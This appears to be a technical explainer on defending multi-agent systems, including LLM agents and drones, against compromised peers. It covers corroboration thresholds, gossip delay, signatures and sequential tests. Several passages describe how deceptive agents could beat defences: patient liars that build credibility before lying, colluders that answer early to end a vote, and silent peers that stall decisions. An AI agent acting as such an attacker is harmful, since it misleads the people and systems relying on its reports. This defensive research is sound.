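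Drone 8, on the far side of town, has no such check for a gas leak at the school. It can reject a report that contradicts itself, names a building that doesn't exist or gives a reading that the sensor could not produce. A competent attacker avoids those mistakes, so its lies pass as often as the truth and the check has a likelihood ratio of 1. If drone 8 used Self-Anchored Consensus, it would score the true and false reports about the same, and the filter would have no sound basis for discarding either. Having the drones write an answer together wouldn't help much either. An honest agent can point out a wrong step in a calculation, but a drone that says "I flew past and detected nothing" only adds another report that the others must take on trust.

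None of these studies tested claims about something that only some agents could observe. Liu and colleagues limit their results to tasks with checkable answers, and Lee and colleagues assume that every question has a well-defined correct answer. These experiments therefore give no reason to expect their gains to carry over to remote hazards, and most probably would not, for the reasons given above.

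The drone can check the claim itself. In the earlier example where one attacker might control all five peers, three or more reports raised the probability of a hazard from 1% to only 7.1%. Suppose the drone then goes to look, with a sensor that detects 70% of real hazards and never gives a false alarm. If it detects gas, the hazard is real. If it detects nothing, the probability falls to 2.2%. The drone learns more from one look than from any number of further reports from peers that may share a controller. Looking takes time, though, and may be dangerous if the leak is real.

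An easier option is to test a consequence of the claim. For example, a large leak might be detectable in the next street, where drone 8 could fly safely.

### Trust learned from past behaviour

If an agent can't check a claim, it can still consider how often the sender has been right before. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, built a system that learns this as it works. Every agent starts with the same credibility, such as 0.5. After each question, a judge gives the group's answer a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The system then updates each agent's credibility, C:

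$$C_{\text{new}} = C_{\text{old}}\,(1 + \eta \times \text{contribution} \times r)$$

Each agent has a credibility score that rises when it contributes to good answers and falls when it contributes to bad ones. The learning rate, η, sets how fast the score changes. A coordinating model receives the scores when it combines the agents' next answers.

In the main tests, three of the five agents were attackers. The scores raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5% for agents using Qwen2.5 7B, and from 23% to 43% for agents using Llama 3.2 3B in a chain. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, accuracy stayed within two points of 31% as the number of attackers rose from one to four, while simpler methods never exceeded 24%. However, 31% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

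A plain majority vote did better than the scores on the school mathematics problems, even though most agents were attackers. Some attackers had switched to the right answer during the discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that honest agents may have persuaded them, or that they switched to avoid exposure after misleading others. The researchers also attribute part of the gap to the judge, which sometimes misjudged contributions to long calculations, giving attackers too much credit. Replacing the judge, GPT-4o mini, with Llama 3.2 3B cut the accuracy of the Qwen agents by 54%. A stronger judge would help, but as Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge, it might be simpler to ask that judge the question directly.

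The attackers in these tests had instructions to mislead from the start, so their records quickly exposed them. A patient attacker would answer honestly until a lie was worth telling. Suppose η is 0.5 and each of five agents contributes a fifth of every good answer, so that each success multiplies an agent's credibility by 1.1. Eight successes take an attacker from 0.5 to the maximum of 1. If it then lies and the judge assigns it 60% of the blame for the bad result, its credibility falls to 0.7, which is still above a newcomer's 0.5. Four more good answers restore it to 1. With these numbers, the attacker could lie once in every five questions and never drop below 0.7.

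A good record is strong evidence that an agent is competent, but almost no evidence about whether it is a patient attacker, because a patient attacker would have the same record or perhaps a better one. Suppose three honest drones have scores of 0.6 each because they missed real leaks, while two compromised drones with better sensors have scores of 1. If votes are weighted by score, the compromised drones win 2.0 to 1.8, although they would lose an unweighted vote three to two. Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that more sophisticated attackers could evade their scores, but they did not test any.

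Learning from results has a further weakness with hazards, because the system learns only from warnings that someone checks. If the drones believe a false warning and stay away from the school, nobody finds out that it was false, and the liar keeps or even gains credibility. An operator could send a drone to inspect a random sample of the places that others are avoiding, which would catch agents that lie often. But an agent that has built up credibility for a single lie would probably have done its damage before the inspection. It is therefore safer to use learned trust to discount peers with bad records than to let a peer with a good record count for more than one report.

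## How the rule slows the spread of information through a network

A corroboration threshold delays true reports as well as false ones. The delays add up because an agent that is still waiting for its last report doesn't pass the claim on, which keeps other agents waiting too. The added delay, which Khan and colleagues call slight, can be a few rounds or several hundred, depending on the threshold, how many agents knew the claim at the start, and whether agents may relay a claim before they accept it. If too few agents witnessed the event, the waiting agents never receive enough reports to act.

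### A slow start and a fast finish

In 1999, Malkhi and colleagues published the first analysis of this delay. Under their rule, a replica accepts and relays an update only after k distinct others have sent it (the paper calls this threshold t). They assume that fewer than k of the n replicas are compromised, and that the source sends the update directly to an initial group of honest replicas, whose size a is at least k. In each round, every replica that has accepted the update sends it to F others. The delay is the expected number of rounds until every honest replica has accepted the update.

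The update spreads in two phases. At first only the original *a* replicas send it. The others collect copies but cannot yet pass it on, so the number of replicas that have accepted the update barely grows. Eventually a few more replicas reach *k* copies and start sending too, which brings others to *k* sooner, and the number grows exponentially. The slow first phase accounts for most of the delay at any threshold above one. At a threshold of one it disappears, because a single copy turns a replica into a sender.

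### The fewest rounds possible

Malkhi and colleagues prove a lower limit on the delay for any method in which agents relay only what they have accepted, no matter how they choose whom to contact. Let A(r) be the number of agents that have accepted the claim after r rounds, and M(r) the total number of copies sent by then.

Every new acceptance requires at least k copies, so

$$A(r) \le a + \frac{M(r)}{k}$$

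In the next round, each agent that has accepted sends at most F copies:

$$M(r+1) \le M(r) + F\,A(r)$$

Call the right-hand side of the first line U(r). It starts at a, because nobody has sent anything yet. In one round it grows by at most F × A(r)/k, and A(r) is never more than U(r), so

$$U(r+1) \le U(r)\left(1 + \frac{F}{k}\right)$$

Repeating this step r times gives

$$A(r) \le a\left(1 + \frac{F}{k}\right)^{r}$$

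The number of agents that have accepted can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1 + F/k per round. If each agent sends one message per round, the number can double every round with a threshold of one, but can grow by only 10% with a threshold of ten. To reach all n agents, the number of rounds must be at least

$$r \ge \frac{\ln(n/a)}{\ln(1 + F/k)}$$

For 1,000 honest agents, with 20 informed at the start and each sending one message per round, the limit is 6 rounds for k = 1, 10 for k = 2 and 42 for k = 10. When k is much larger than F, the limit is roughly proportional to k.

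### Random gossip is much slower than the limit

The limit assumes that no copy is wasted. To reach it, agents would have to send all their messages to a few recipients until those reached the threshold, then move on to the next few. Random gossip instead spreads the copies across the whole network. In the example, the 20 informed agents send 2,000 copies in the first hundred rounds, or about two per agent in the network. With a threshold of ten, almost certainly no new agent has accepted by then.

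The table compares the limit with the approximate time random gossip takes in the same example, calculated from average behaviour.

| Reports required (k) | Fewest rounds possible | Random gossip, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 29 |
| 10 | 42 | 320 |

With a threshold of ten, it takes about 190 rounds for even one more agent to accept the claim. Half of the agents have accepted it by about round 300, and the rest follow within about 20 more rounds. At one round per second, a threshold of ten lengthens the wait from 13 seconds to more than five minutes, and rounds last longer if a language model has to read each message.

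Relaying helps little here. If only the 20 informed agents sent reports, working through the whole network in turn, every agent would have its ten reports after about 500 rounds. Malkhi and colleagues point out that for large thresholds, spreading information with or without relaying takes the same time to within a constant factor, because most of the waiting is over by the time new agents can join in.

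They also give a formula for how the delay of random gossip grows. When at least 2k agents know the claim at the start, the delay is at most proportional to

$$\frac{k}{F}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{1-\frac{1}{3k}} + \frac{\log n}{F}$$

For k = 10, the exponent is 0.97, so doubling the size of the network without adding witnesses almost doubles the delay. In ordinary gossip, doubling the size adds only a round or two.

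More initial witnesses make the wait much shorter. Malkhi and colleagues' storage system, Fleet, would send each update to at least √(2kn) servers, or 141 in this example. Random gossip that starts from 141 agents instead of 20 needs about 70 rounds. Designers can set the starting number for a database, but the number of drones that detect a gas leak depends on how many happen to fly past it.

### Less delay means more messages for someone

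Agents can also shorten the wait by exchanging more messages. Suppose every agent receives L messages per round for D rounds. Of those DL messages, only a share of about a/n comes from the agents that knew the claim at the start. Nobody new can accept until k of those agents have reached the same recipient, so DL × a/n has to be about k. This gives

$$D \times L \gtrsim \frac{kn}{a}$$

Malkhi and colleagues prove a version of the trade-off between delay and load, up to a constant factor, for thresholds above 2 log n. Halving the delay therefore roughly doubles the load on the busiest agents.

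Their fastest method deliberately puts that load on a few agents. It divides the replicas into blocks of 4k and arranges the blocks as a tree. Each replica sends its messages at random to members of the top block and of the two blocks just below its own. The top block quickly collects enough copies to accept the update, which then moves down the tree one level at a time. The delay is close to the lower limit, but each replica in the top block receives about nF/12k messages per round. For k = 10 and F = 1, that is about 8 messages in a network of 1,000 and over 8,000 in a network of a million. In simulations with a threshold of 16, the tree was far faster than random gossip when only 17 replicas started with the update. When √(2kn) replicas started with it, random gossip was faster for every system size likely in practice.

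A tree works better in a company's data centre than in a group of drones, because somebody has to lay it out and keep it up to date. It also gives an attacker an obvious set of machines to overload.

### Relaying first and checking the path

The lower limit depends on the rule that agents relay only what they have accepted. Minsky and Schneider (2003), in *Tolerating malicious gossip*, dropped that rule. Their agents pass a claim on at once, together with a list of the agents it has travelled through. Pavlovič (2009), in *Scalable Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Gossip*, explains the method, which is called path verification. (Waiting for k agents that have themselves accepted the claim is called direct verification.)

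Suppose drone 5 detects a leak and tells drone 6, which tells drone 8. Drone 8 records the path as 5, 6. If drone 9 also detects the leak and its report arrives through drone 10, drone 8 records a second path, 9, 10. The two paths are disjoint, meaning they have no drone in common. An agent accepts a claim when it has f + 1 disjoint paths, where f is the largest number of compromised agents it has to tolerate, so two paths are enough to tolerate one compromised drone.

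Each recipient adds the sender's name to the message's path, so a compromised drone can lie about where a message came from but can't keep its own name off the path. Every false path therefore contains at least one compromised drone. Since disjoint paths share no members, f compromised drones can produce at most f disjoint false paths, and at least one of any f + 1 disjoint paths contains no compromised drones. If drone 5's report reaches drone 8 through both drone 6 and drone 7, the two paths share drone 5 and count as one, so a drone can't corroborate its own report, true or false, by sending it along several routes.

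Because agents no longer wait before relaying, a claim can spread as fast as ordinary gossip from the first round. Each agent still has to collect f + 1 separate paths, where f is the number of faults tolerated, and the total delay is proportional to log n + f. In the simulations of 1,000 agents that Pavlovič reproduces, the delay rises linearly with f.

If every agent kept and forwarded every path it had heard of, the number of paths would grow exponentially, so Minsky and Schneider use rules for which ones to keep. In one version, each agent keeps only the paths of the most recent reports and forwards the youngest. This starts fast but finishes slowly, the opposite of direct verification, and running the two side by side was significantly faster than either alone. Forwarding a bundle of paths in each message, rather than one, greatly reduced the delay but used more memory and bandwidth.

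Path verification also remains slow in large networks if the attacker's share of agents stays the same, because the delay grows with f. With 5% of agents compromised, f is 50 in a network of 1,000 agents and 5,000 in a network of 100,000. Pavlovič considers this impractical for large systems.

Drones' connections also change as they move. Maurer, Tixeuil and Défago (2014), in *Reliable Communication in a Dynamic Network in the Presence of Byzantine Faults*, show that requiring disjoint paths is then too strict. Suppose at most one drone is compromised and a message arrives by three routes, through drones A and B, through B and C, and through A and C. Any two of these routes share a drone, so no two are disjoint. But whichever drone is compromised, one route avoids it, so the message must be genuine. In their protocol, agents accept a message when no set of f agents could have touched every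 route it took.

Maurer and colleagues prove that, when up to f agents may be dishonest, two honest agents can communicate reliably if and only if removing any 2f of the others would still leave a route between them. The threshold is 2f because f agents may block the true message, and no group of f agents must be able to tamper with it on all the routes that remain. Using data on people moving around a conference and on the Paris metro timetable, they found that relaying messages this way was a large improvement on waiting for the sender and recipient to meet.

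### Endorsements that survive relaying

Direct and path verification both become slower as the operator allows for more compromised agents, even if none is compromised. *Collective Endorsement and the Dissemination Problem in Malicious Environments* (Lakshmanan, Manohar and colleagues, 2004) describes a method whose delay depends on how many agents are misbehaving at the time.

It uses message authentication codes, short tags that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone who holds the same key can check the tag. The keys come from a common pool, and each server gets a selection of them, arranged so that any two servers have exactly one key in common. (Most of the pool can be pictured as the points of a square grid, with each server holding the points on one line. Two lines that aren't parallel cross at one point, and servers with parallel lines share an extra key instead.)

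The method then works as follows:

1. A server that accepts an update computes a tag for it with every key it holds.
2. Servers exchange tags at random each round. They store and forward tags that they can't check themselves.
3. When a server receives a tag made with one of its own keys, it checks the tag and discards it if it is wrong.
4. Once a server has verified f + 1 tags made with different keys, none of them its own, it accepts the update and adds its own tags.

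The server shares only one key with each of the others, so f + 1 valid tags must come from at least f + 1 different servers. At least one of those is honest, and honest servers make tags only for updates they have accepted. Any number of servers, including compromised ones, can relay the tags without affecting the count.

With no compromised servers, an update takes at most about twice as long to spread as in the best ordinary gossip, because one set of tags has to spread first, followed by a second set from the servers that accepted the update because of the first. Compromised servers can slow this down by circulating false tags. A server without the key can't tell a false tag from a true one, so it has to choose which to keep when they conflict. Lakshmanan and colleagues found that always keeping the newest tag worked better than keeping the first, because no false tag could then block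 a true one permanently. In their simulations of 1,000 servers, each additional compromised server added about one round, and raising the number of compromised servers the system was built to tolerate added almost nothing.

They also ran collective endorsement and a version of path verification on thirty Linux machines, with fifteen-second rounds. As in the simulations, the delay of collective endorsement rose with the number of machines that actually misbehaved, while the delay of path verification also rose with the number the operator chose to tolerate. The malicious machines sent random tags against collective endorsement but only empty replies against path verification, so the test is better evidence of what each method's delay depends on than of which method withstands attacks better.

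The faster method needed messages and stored data about ten times as large as path verification did. A server has to forward tags for every key in the pool, which held 132 keys in this test. For 1,000 servers the pool would need at least 1,406 keys, so a fully endorsed update would carry about 22 kilobytes of tags at a typical 16 bytes each. A data centre could handle that easily, but it is a lot to add to a one-sentence gas leak warning, particularly over a weak radio link.

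Collective endorsement also needs more witnesses at the start than direct or path verification, which can begin with f + 1 honest ones. It needs more because other servers must share enough different keys with the first group, and some servers in that group have keys in common. In simulations with 1,000 servers and f = 10, the first group needed 2f + 1 servers plus two or three more, for a total of 23 or 24 instead of 11.

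### What signatures save

All three methods avoid digital signatures, although in a database one copy signed by the source can replace corroboration. Lakshmanan and colleagues note that signatures make the problem the same as in a network where machines fail only by crashing. In the example with 1,000 agents, signatures would cut the delay from about 320 rounds to 13.

Maurer and colleagues object to the computing time and the work of distributing keys. They also object that the method assumes the attacker has not stolen any honest agent's secret key, and that key distribution generally requires a trusted body, which can fail. The computing time matters much less now, especially compared with the time it takes to run a language model, but the other objections still stand.

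A single signed copy is enough only for claims whose source is right by definition, such as database updates. A drone's signature doesn't show that there is gas at the school, so the other drones still need more witnesses.

Signatures can still make those witnesses' reports travel faster. Suppose each drone that detects a leak signs its own report, and every drone forwards signed reports immediately without acting on them. A recipient accepts the claim once it has reports signed by k different witnesses. Nobody can forge a witness's report along the way, so the drones don't need to track paths or attach thousands of tags. In a network of 1,000 agents, random gossip carries one signed report to everyone in about 17 rounds. If 20 agents have witnessed the event and messages are large enough to hold all their reports, every agent should have ten of them by then. This compares with 320 rounds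 when agents relay a claim only after accepting it.

With that design, "slight" fairly describes the delay the network adds. The drawback is that agents carry and store unconfirmed claims, including an attacker's. Limiting how many unconfirmed reports each agent may have in circulation would keep an attacker from filling the others' memories. Ordinary software should also hold these reports back from the language model until they reach the threshold, since models often adopt claims they have merely read.

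### The lone true witness

None of these methods helps a true claim that has fewer than k honest witnesses. In path verification, each disjoint path must begin with a different witness. In collective endorsement, only servers that have accepted the claim make tags.

How often this happens depends on how thinly the agents are spread. Suppose an average of three drones detect each real hazard, and the number varies according to a Poisson distribution. The table shows the share of real hazards that never become known beyond the drones that detected them, even with no compromised drones and unlimited time.

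| Reports required (k) | Hazards that never spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 65% |

At a threshold of one, the table lists only hazards that no drone detected. At a threshold of three, the rule suppresses reports of 37% of all hazards. This is much worse than a delay of seconds or minutes, and the average delay of the reports that do get through would not show it.

A lone witness is better off if agents relay claims before accepting them. Under direct verification, drones that hear from the witness don't pass the warning on, so drones the witness doesn't contact never learn of it. With signed reports or path verification, the warning reaches the whole fleet as an unconfirmed claim, and a drone near the school can inspect it. If sensors detect 70% of real leaks, getting the two additional reports needed to reach a threshold of three takes about three more visits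 on average. An attacker can exploit this by inventing leaks, but each false report wastes a few flights rather than leaving an entire school unsearched.

Even k witnesses may not be enough if agents discard old items, as most gossip systems do to save space. In their test, Lakshmanan and colleagues had machines drop each update after 25 rounds, which was long enough for their method. But under random gossip with direct verification, 20 witnesses and a threshold of ten, an agent in a network of 1,000 would have received an average of half a report by then, so the claim would disappear before any new agent accepted it.

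### Networks with fixed neighbours

When any agent can contact any other, k witnesses are always enough for a claim to spread eventually. In many systems, though, each agent can contact only some of the others. Robots may reach only those within radio range, and software agents may talk only to those in the same workflow. An agent that hears from the same few neighbours every round may never find k of them that have accepted the claim, even if k or more agents elsewhere in the network have.

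Some research on such networks concerns when a message from one trusted source will reach everyone. For the Certified Propagation Algorithm, which uses the f + 1 rule, *Reliable Broadcast in Dynamic Networks with Locally Bounded Byzantine Failures* shows that the message will do so if the agents can be arranged in levels outwards from the source so that each agent beyond the source's own neighbours, which accept its message directly, has at least 2f + 1 neighbours in earlier levels. Up to f of those may be compromised and stay silent, which leaves at least f + 1 to pass the message on. *Broadcast Using Certified Propagation Algorithm in Presence of Byzantine Faults* refines this into a necessary and sufficient condition, and *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) gives a condition based on robustness, the property that Self-Anchored Consensus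 also requires of a network.

When no trusted source can confirm a hazard, agents must decide how many witnesses are enough. Mathematicians study this as bootstrap percolation, in which some agents start out active and any other agent becomes active once at least k of its neighbours are. In *Bootstrap percolation on the random graph $G_{n,p}$*, Janson, Łuczak and colleagues (2012) quote Lewis Carroll's rule, "What I tell you three times is true", and suggest that bootstrap percolation may be a fair model of how rumours and beliefs spread.

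They analyse networks in which each pair of agents is linked with the same probability p, and the witnesses are scattered at random. For a threshold of two or more, the critical number of witnesses is approximately

$$a_c = \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\left(\frac{(k-1)!}{n\,p^{k}}\right)^{\frac{1}{k-1}}$$

If the number of initial witnesses is clearly below the critical number, the claim barely spreads. The final number of agents that accept it, including the witnesses, is at most k/(k − 1) times the number of witnesses, and so at most double. Almost every agent accepts the claim when the number of witnesses is clearly above the critical number. Intermediate outcomes are rare, and near the critical number one additional witness can decide which outcome occurs.

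Janson and colleagues also give a more exact version of the formula. For 10,000 agents with an average of 20 neighbours each, it gives a critical number of about 13 witnesses for a threshold of two, 120 for three and 320 for four. If 50 agents detected a hazard, nearly all 10,000 would learn of it with a threshold of two, but with a threshold of three, at most a couple of dozen more would. An operator who raised the threshold from two to three as a modest precaution could stop most true reports from spreading and not notice, because each agent would still appear to be working correctly.

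The time a claim takes to spread depends on the number of witnesses in much the same way. If that number is only just above critical, the claim goes through a long period in which each round adds very few agents. Growth then becomes faster than exponential, leaving a few stragglers at the end. Some agents may never accept the claim because they have fewer than k neighbours. This is extremely rare when agents have an average of 20 neighbours, but with an average of six, about 6% have fewer than three. These agents would never accept a claim they had not witnessed themselves, and compromised neighbours that stay silent would leave more agents in the same position.

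### Clusters and long-distance links

Witnesses to a physical event are usually close together, and agents near one another often share neighbours. The rule behaves quite differently in a network with this structure.

Suppose the same 10,000 agents form a ring, each linked to the ten nearest on either side, so that everyone still has 20 neighbours. With a threshold of three, three adjacent witnesses are enough to inform the whole ring. The nearest eight agents on each side are neighbours of all three witnesses, so they accept the claim in the first round, and the next eight on each side accept it in the second. At that rate, the claim takes 625 rounds to cover the ring. The random network needs far more witnesses, but with 150 scattered through it, the claim reaches nearly everyone in about ten rounds.

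Replacing a few local links with long-distance ones speeds up ordinary gossip in a ring network. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, show why this often fails for complex contagions, their term for behaviours or beliefs that people or agents adopt only after exposure to more than one source.

A single long link brings a distant agent one report. With a threshold of three, that agent does nothing, and nor do its neighbours. To start the claim spreading in a new part of the ring, a shortcut needs three links to convince one agent there, two more to convince a neighbour of that agent, and one more to convince a third. In general the number of links required between the two neighbourhoods is

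$$k + (k-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

That is one link for a threshold of one, three for a threshold of two and six for a threshold of three. Links placed at random will almost never line up this way, and each time an operator replaces a local link with a long one, the chain already carrying the claim gets weaker.

Centola and Macy simulated a claim spreading across a grid of 40,000 agents, each with eight neighbours, starting from one agent and everyone around it. When agents needed only one source, replacing even a few local links with random ones sped up the spread. When they needed two, a few replacements made no difference and a moderate number helped, but once about a tenth of the links were random, the claim usually failed to spread across the network. In a network where a few agents had very many links and most had few, replacing one link in a thousand was enough to stop nearly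 every claim. The well-connected agents couldn't make up for this because each counted as only one source.

*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds, by contrast, that long links speed up the spread if agents occasionally adopt something with fewer sources than their threshold, because one link is then sometimes enough to start a new cluster. Centola and Macy had also tried thresholds with some randomness and found little change, so the result depends on how the randomness works. This may matter a great deal for people, who don't count their sources exactly. It is of little use for a security rule, because an agent that sometimes accepts a single report from far away will sometimes accept an attacker's.

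An operator who wants both speed and a strict threshold of k reports can keep the local links and add long ones in bundles of at least k(k + 1)/2 between the same two neighbourhoods. Signing the reports is simpler if the agents can manage the keys. Each signed report needs only one chain of honest agents to reach a recipient, so a single long link can carry all k reports.

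## How long one decision waits, and when to stop waiting

An agent can ask its peers directly instead of waiting for gossip to bring it reports, and the delay then depends mainly on how fast they answer. Suppose drone 8 has heard a warning about the school and asks five peers at once whether they have detected gas there. All five are honest and know about the leak. Each takes 10 seconds to answer on average, because a language model has to read the question and write a reply. The response times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, so a peer that hasn't answered is equally likely to answer in the next second however long the drone has waited.

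With five answers outstanding, the first arrives after an average of 10/5 = 2 seconds. Four peers then remain, so the next answer takes another 10/4 = 2.5 seconds. If μ is the average response time, the average wait for the k-th of n answers is

$$T = \mu\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-k+1}\right)$$

Three answers take 7.8 seconds and all five take 22.8. Asking three peers one after another would take 30. Waiting for three answers instead of acting on the first adds only 5.8 seconds, because the drone doesn't have to wait for the two slowest peers.

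Compromised peers can take that advantage away by staying silent. The table gives the average wait in seconds.

| Answers required (k) | All five answer | One stays silent | Two stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 20.8 | never |
| 5 | 22.8 | never | never |

At a threshold of three, two silent peers more than double the wait, because the drone now needs an answer from every honest peer, including the slowest.

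The table assumes that every honest peer knows about the leak. In the earlier five-peer example, 27% of real hazards never drew three reports, however long the drone waited. If peers that detected nothing reply "no gas" instead of keeping quiet, the drone can stop waiting after three such replies, because only two peers are left to confirm the leak and it needs three. But it can't tell a slow peer from one that will never answer, so it also needs a time limit.

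### Response times with long tails

Real response times are often much more uneven than this. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) timed three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1) as they worked on the same problems in rounds. The table shows how many seconds the fastest, middle and slowest model took per round.

| Problems | Fastest | Middle | Slowest |
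|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.3 | 4.4 | 15.2 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 45.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 5.8 | 29.4 | 370.6 |

If three response times were exponentially distributed, the slowest would take 2.2 times as long as the middle one on average. Here it took between 3.5 and 13 times as long. Leaving out one slow model would not have solved the problem, because on the school mathematics DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in 50% of rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42%.

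When response times have a long tail, skipping the slowest peer saves more time, and an attacker who prevents this causes a longer delay. On the AIME problems, an agent that needed two answers out of three would wait an average of 29 seconds. If one of the three, chosen at random, stayed silent, the agent would need answers from both of the others, and two times out of three one of them would be the slowest. The average wait would rise to about 257 seconds, almost nine times as long. If response times were exponentially distributed, the wait would less than double.

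Long-tailed delays also change what an agent should do about a late answer. If delays are exponentially distributed, the expected remaining wait is the same however long the agent has already waited. With a long tail, a peer that is already late will probably be much later still, so it makes sense to give up and ask another peer. This works if the delay comes from a busy server, but less well if the question is hard, because the next peer will probably be slow too.

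### What voting adds in practice

Running several models in parallel can add fairly little delay when the tasks are simple. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, describe a system from the company Lyzr that splits office work, such as checking invoices, into small steps. Five model calls attempt each step, and the system groups the answers by meaning and chooses from the largest group. They report that waiting for the slowest of the five calls adds about 47% to the latency of a single call.

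If response times were exponential, the slowest of five calls would take 128% longer than an average call. We would expect a 47% increase if the times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 40% of the average. That much variation is plausible for short, similar tasks, but the 47% figure does not carry over to problems like those Ruan and colleagues timed.

The system also asks for more answers when the first five disagree too much, which happened in about 11% of steps. It adds four calls at a time, up to thirteen in all. If each batch takes about as long as the first, a disputed step takes two or three times as long as an undisputed one. An attacker who controlled some of the calls could therefore slow the system by disagreeing, though Patel and colleagues treated errors as accidental and did not test this.

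Compromised agents can cause a worse delay when one agent leads the vote. The leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, the group starts again, often with a new leader, so several compromised leaders in a row can waste several rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system without a leader. Its worker agents write answers at the same time. Evaluator agents then score every answer, exchange their scores and combine them with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. A minority of dishonest evaluators can't move this median very far.

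DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless of the number of compromised agents, while the delay of two leader-based designs grew almost in proportion to that number. The comparison favours DecentLLMs in two ways. Jo simulated the leader-based designs in their worst case, with compromised leaders one after another, and timed DecentLLMs only from when the evaluators broadcast their scores. The steady time still reflects a real advantage, because no single agent can force the group to start again. But the compromised agents in these experiments inserted advertisements, changed numbers and gave dishonest scores. None withheld answers, so the experiments did not test the kind of delay that silent peers caused for drone 8. DecentLLMs relies on a time limit to deal with missing answers, and Jo recommends setting it conservatively because models differ in speed. A generous limit would let one silent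 worker delay every decision until the limit expires.

### Stopping once enough agents agree

Ruan and colleagues built a system, Aegean, that doesn't wait for slow agents. Three agents answer a problem, read one another's reasoning and answer again. Aegean stops when two of the three agree on an answer for two rounds in a row, and cancels any work still in progress. Ruan and colleagues compared it with a system that waits for all three agents in every round and takes a majority vote after a set number of rounds.

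With commercial models, Aegean cut the average time from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds on the school mathematics problems and from 543.6 to 198.8 seconds on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the slower system's. Part of the saving came from running fewer rounds rather than from ignoring the slowest agent. The largest reported speed-up, about twentyfold, was on a busy local server where requests to the slower system had piled up.

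When Aegean stopped after one round of agreement, it took 4.8 seconds per school mathematics problem and got 85% right. Requiring two rounds raised accuracy to about 98%. Requiring four took 9.7 seconds and was no more accurate than requiring two. Longer discussion can even do harm, as Kaesberg (2024) found with older models in the thesis *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*.

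Ruan and colleagues also varied the number of matching answers required from five agents on the Olympiad problems. Accepting the first answer took 17 seconds, but almost none of those answers were right. On hard problems, the first agent to reply may be the one that did the least work. Waiting for three matching answers took 1,346 seconds and gave about 43% accuracy. Waiting for all five to match took 1,695 seconds and did not improve accuracy.

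Aegean's guarantees hold only if agents never lie, though they may crash. A liar also has an advantage in any system that stops early, because it doesn't need time to think. Two colluding agents could immediately give the same false answer and keep repeating it, and Aegean would cancel the honest agent before that agent finished. The condition k ≥ f + 1 therefore still has to hold among the agents that answer first. Agreement over two rounds doesn't count as two independent confirmations, because the agents have read one another's answers by the second round.

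### Wald's sequential test

A fixed threshold treats three confirmations the same whether or not several peers have replied "no gas". The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that uses every answer and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. The agent keeps a running total of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which is the logarithm of the number by which the answers so far have multiplied the odds. It accepts the claim when the total reaches an upper limit A, rejects it when the total falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise asks for another answer. The limits depend on the error rates the operator will tolerate:

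$$A = \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

α is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and β is the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a true one. If both are 5%, A is 2.94 and B is −2.94. So the drone accepts the claim once the answers have multiplied the odds that it is true by 19, and rejects it once they have divided those odds by 19.

In the five-peer example, a report of gas multiplied the odds by 6.3, which adds 1.84 to the total. A reply of "no gas" multiplies the odds by 0.41, as silence did in that example, and so subtracts 0.89. The drone accepts the claim after two reports of gas in a row and rejects it after four denials in a row. If the first two answers conflict, it keeps asking.

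Wald also gave an approximate formula for the average number of answers, N, when the claim is true:

$$E[N \mid H] \approx \frac{(1-\beta)A + \beta B}{D}$$

D is the average amount that one answer adds to the total when the claim is true. For the drones it is 0.63 × 1.84 − 0.37 × 0.89, or 0.83, which gives 3.2 answers. When there is no hazard, each answer subtracts 0.62 on average, and the matching formula gives 4.3 answers. Both figures are too low because the total usually jumps past a limit. Following every possible sequence of answers gives averages of 4.5 with a hazard and 5.5 without one, and actual error rates of 2.0% for false action and 2.9% for missed action.

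A fixed rule that keeps both error rates below 5% needs eight peers and a threshold of three. The drone can get much of Wald's saving without the test by asking the eight peers one at a time and stopping when the result is settled, after three reports of gas or six denials. It then needs an average of 4.7 answers when there is a hazard and 6.6 when there isn't.

Asking one peer at a time uses fewer messages but takes longer. At 10 seconds each, 4.5 answers take 45 seconds. If the drone asks eight peers at once and applies the test to each answer as it arrives, it has five answers after an average of 8.8 seconds.

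The limits are based on error rates, which don't reflect how common hazards are. If 1% of buildings have a hazard, multiplying the odds by 19 raises the probability to only 16%. A drone that must reach 50% before acting needs a factor of 99, so its upper limit should be ln 99, or about 4.6.

A more serious problem is that Wald's test treats the answers as independent, so it counts copies of one report as separate evidence. Two colluding agents that answer immediately can push the test to its upper limit before any honest peer replies. If the drone allowed for the earlier 10% chance that one attacker is behind every report, agreement could count for at most a factor of 10, short of the required 19, however many peers it asked.

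So a drone that uses the test should still require at least f + 1 distinct peers to confirm a claim. Once it has those confirmations, it can use the test's running total to decide whether to keep asking.

### A sequential test for model debates

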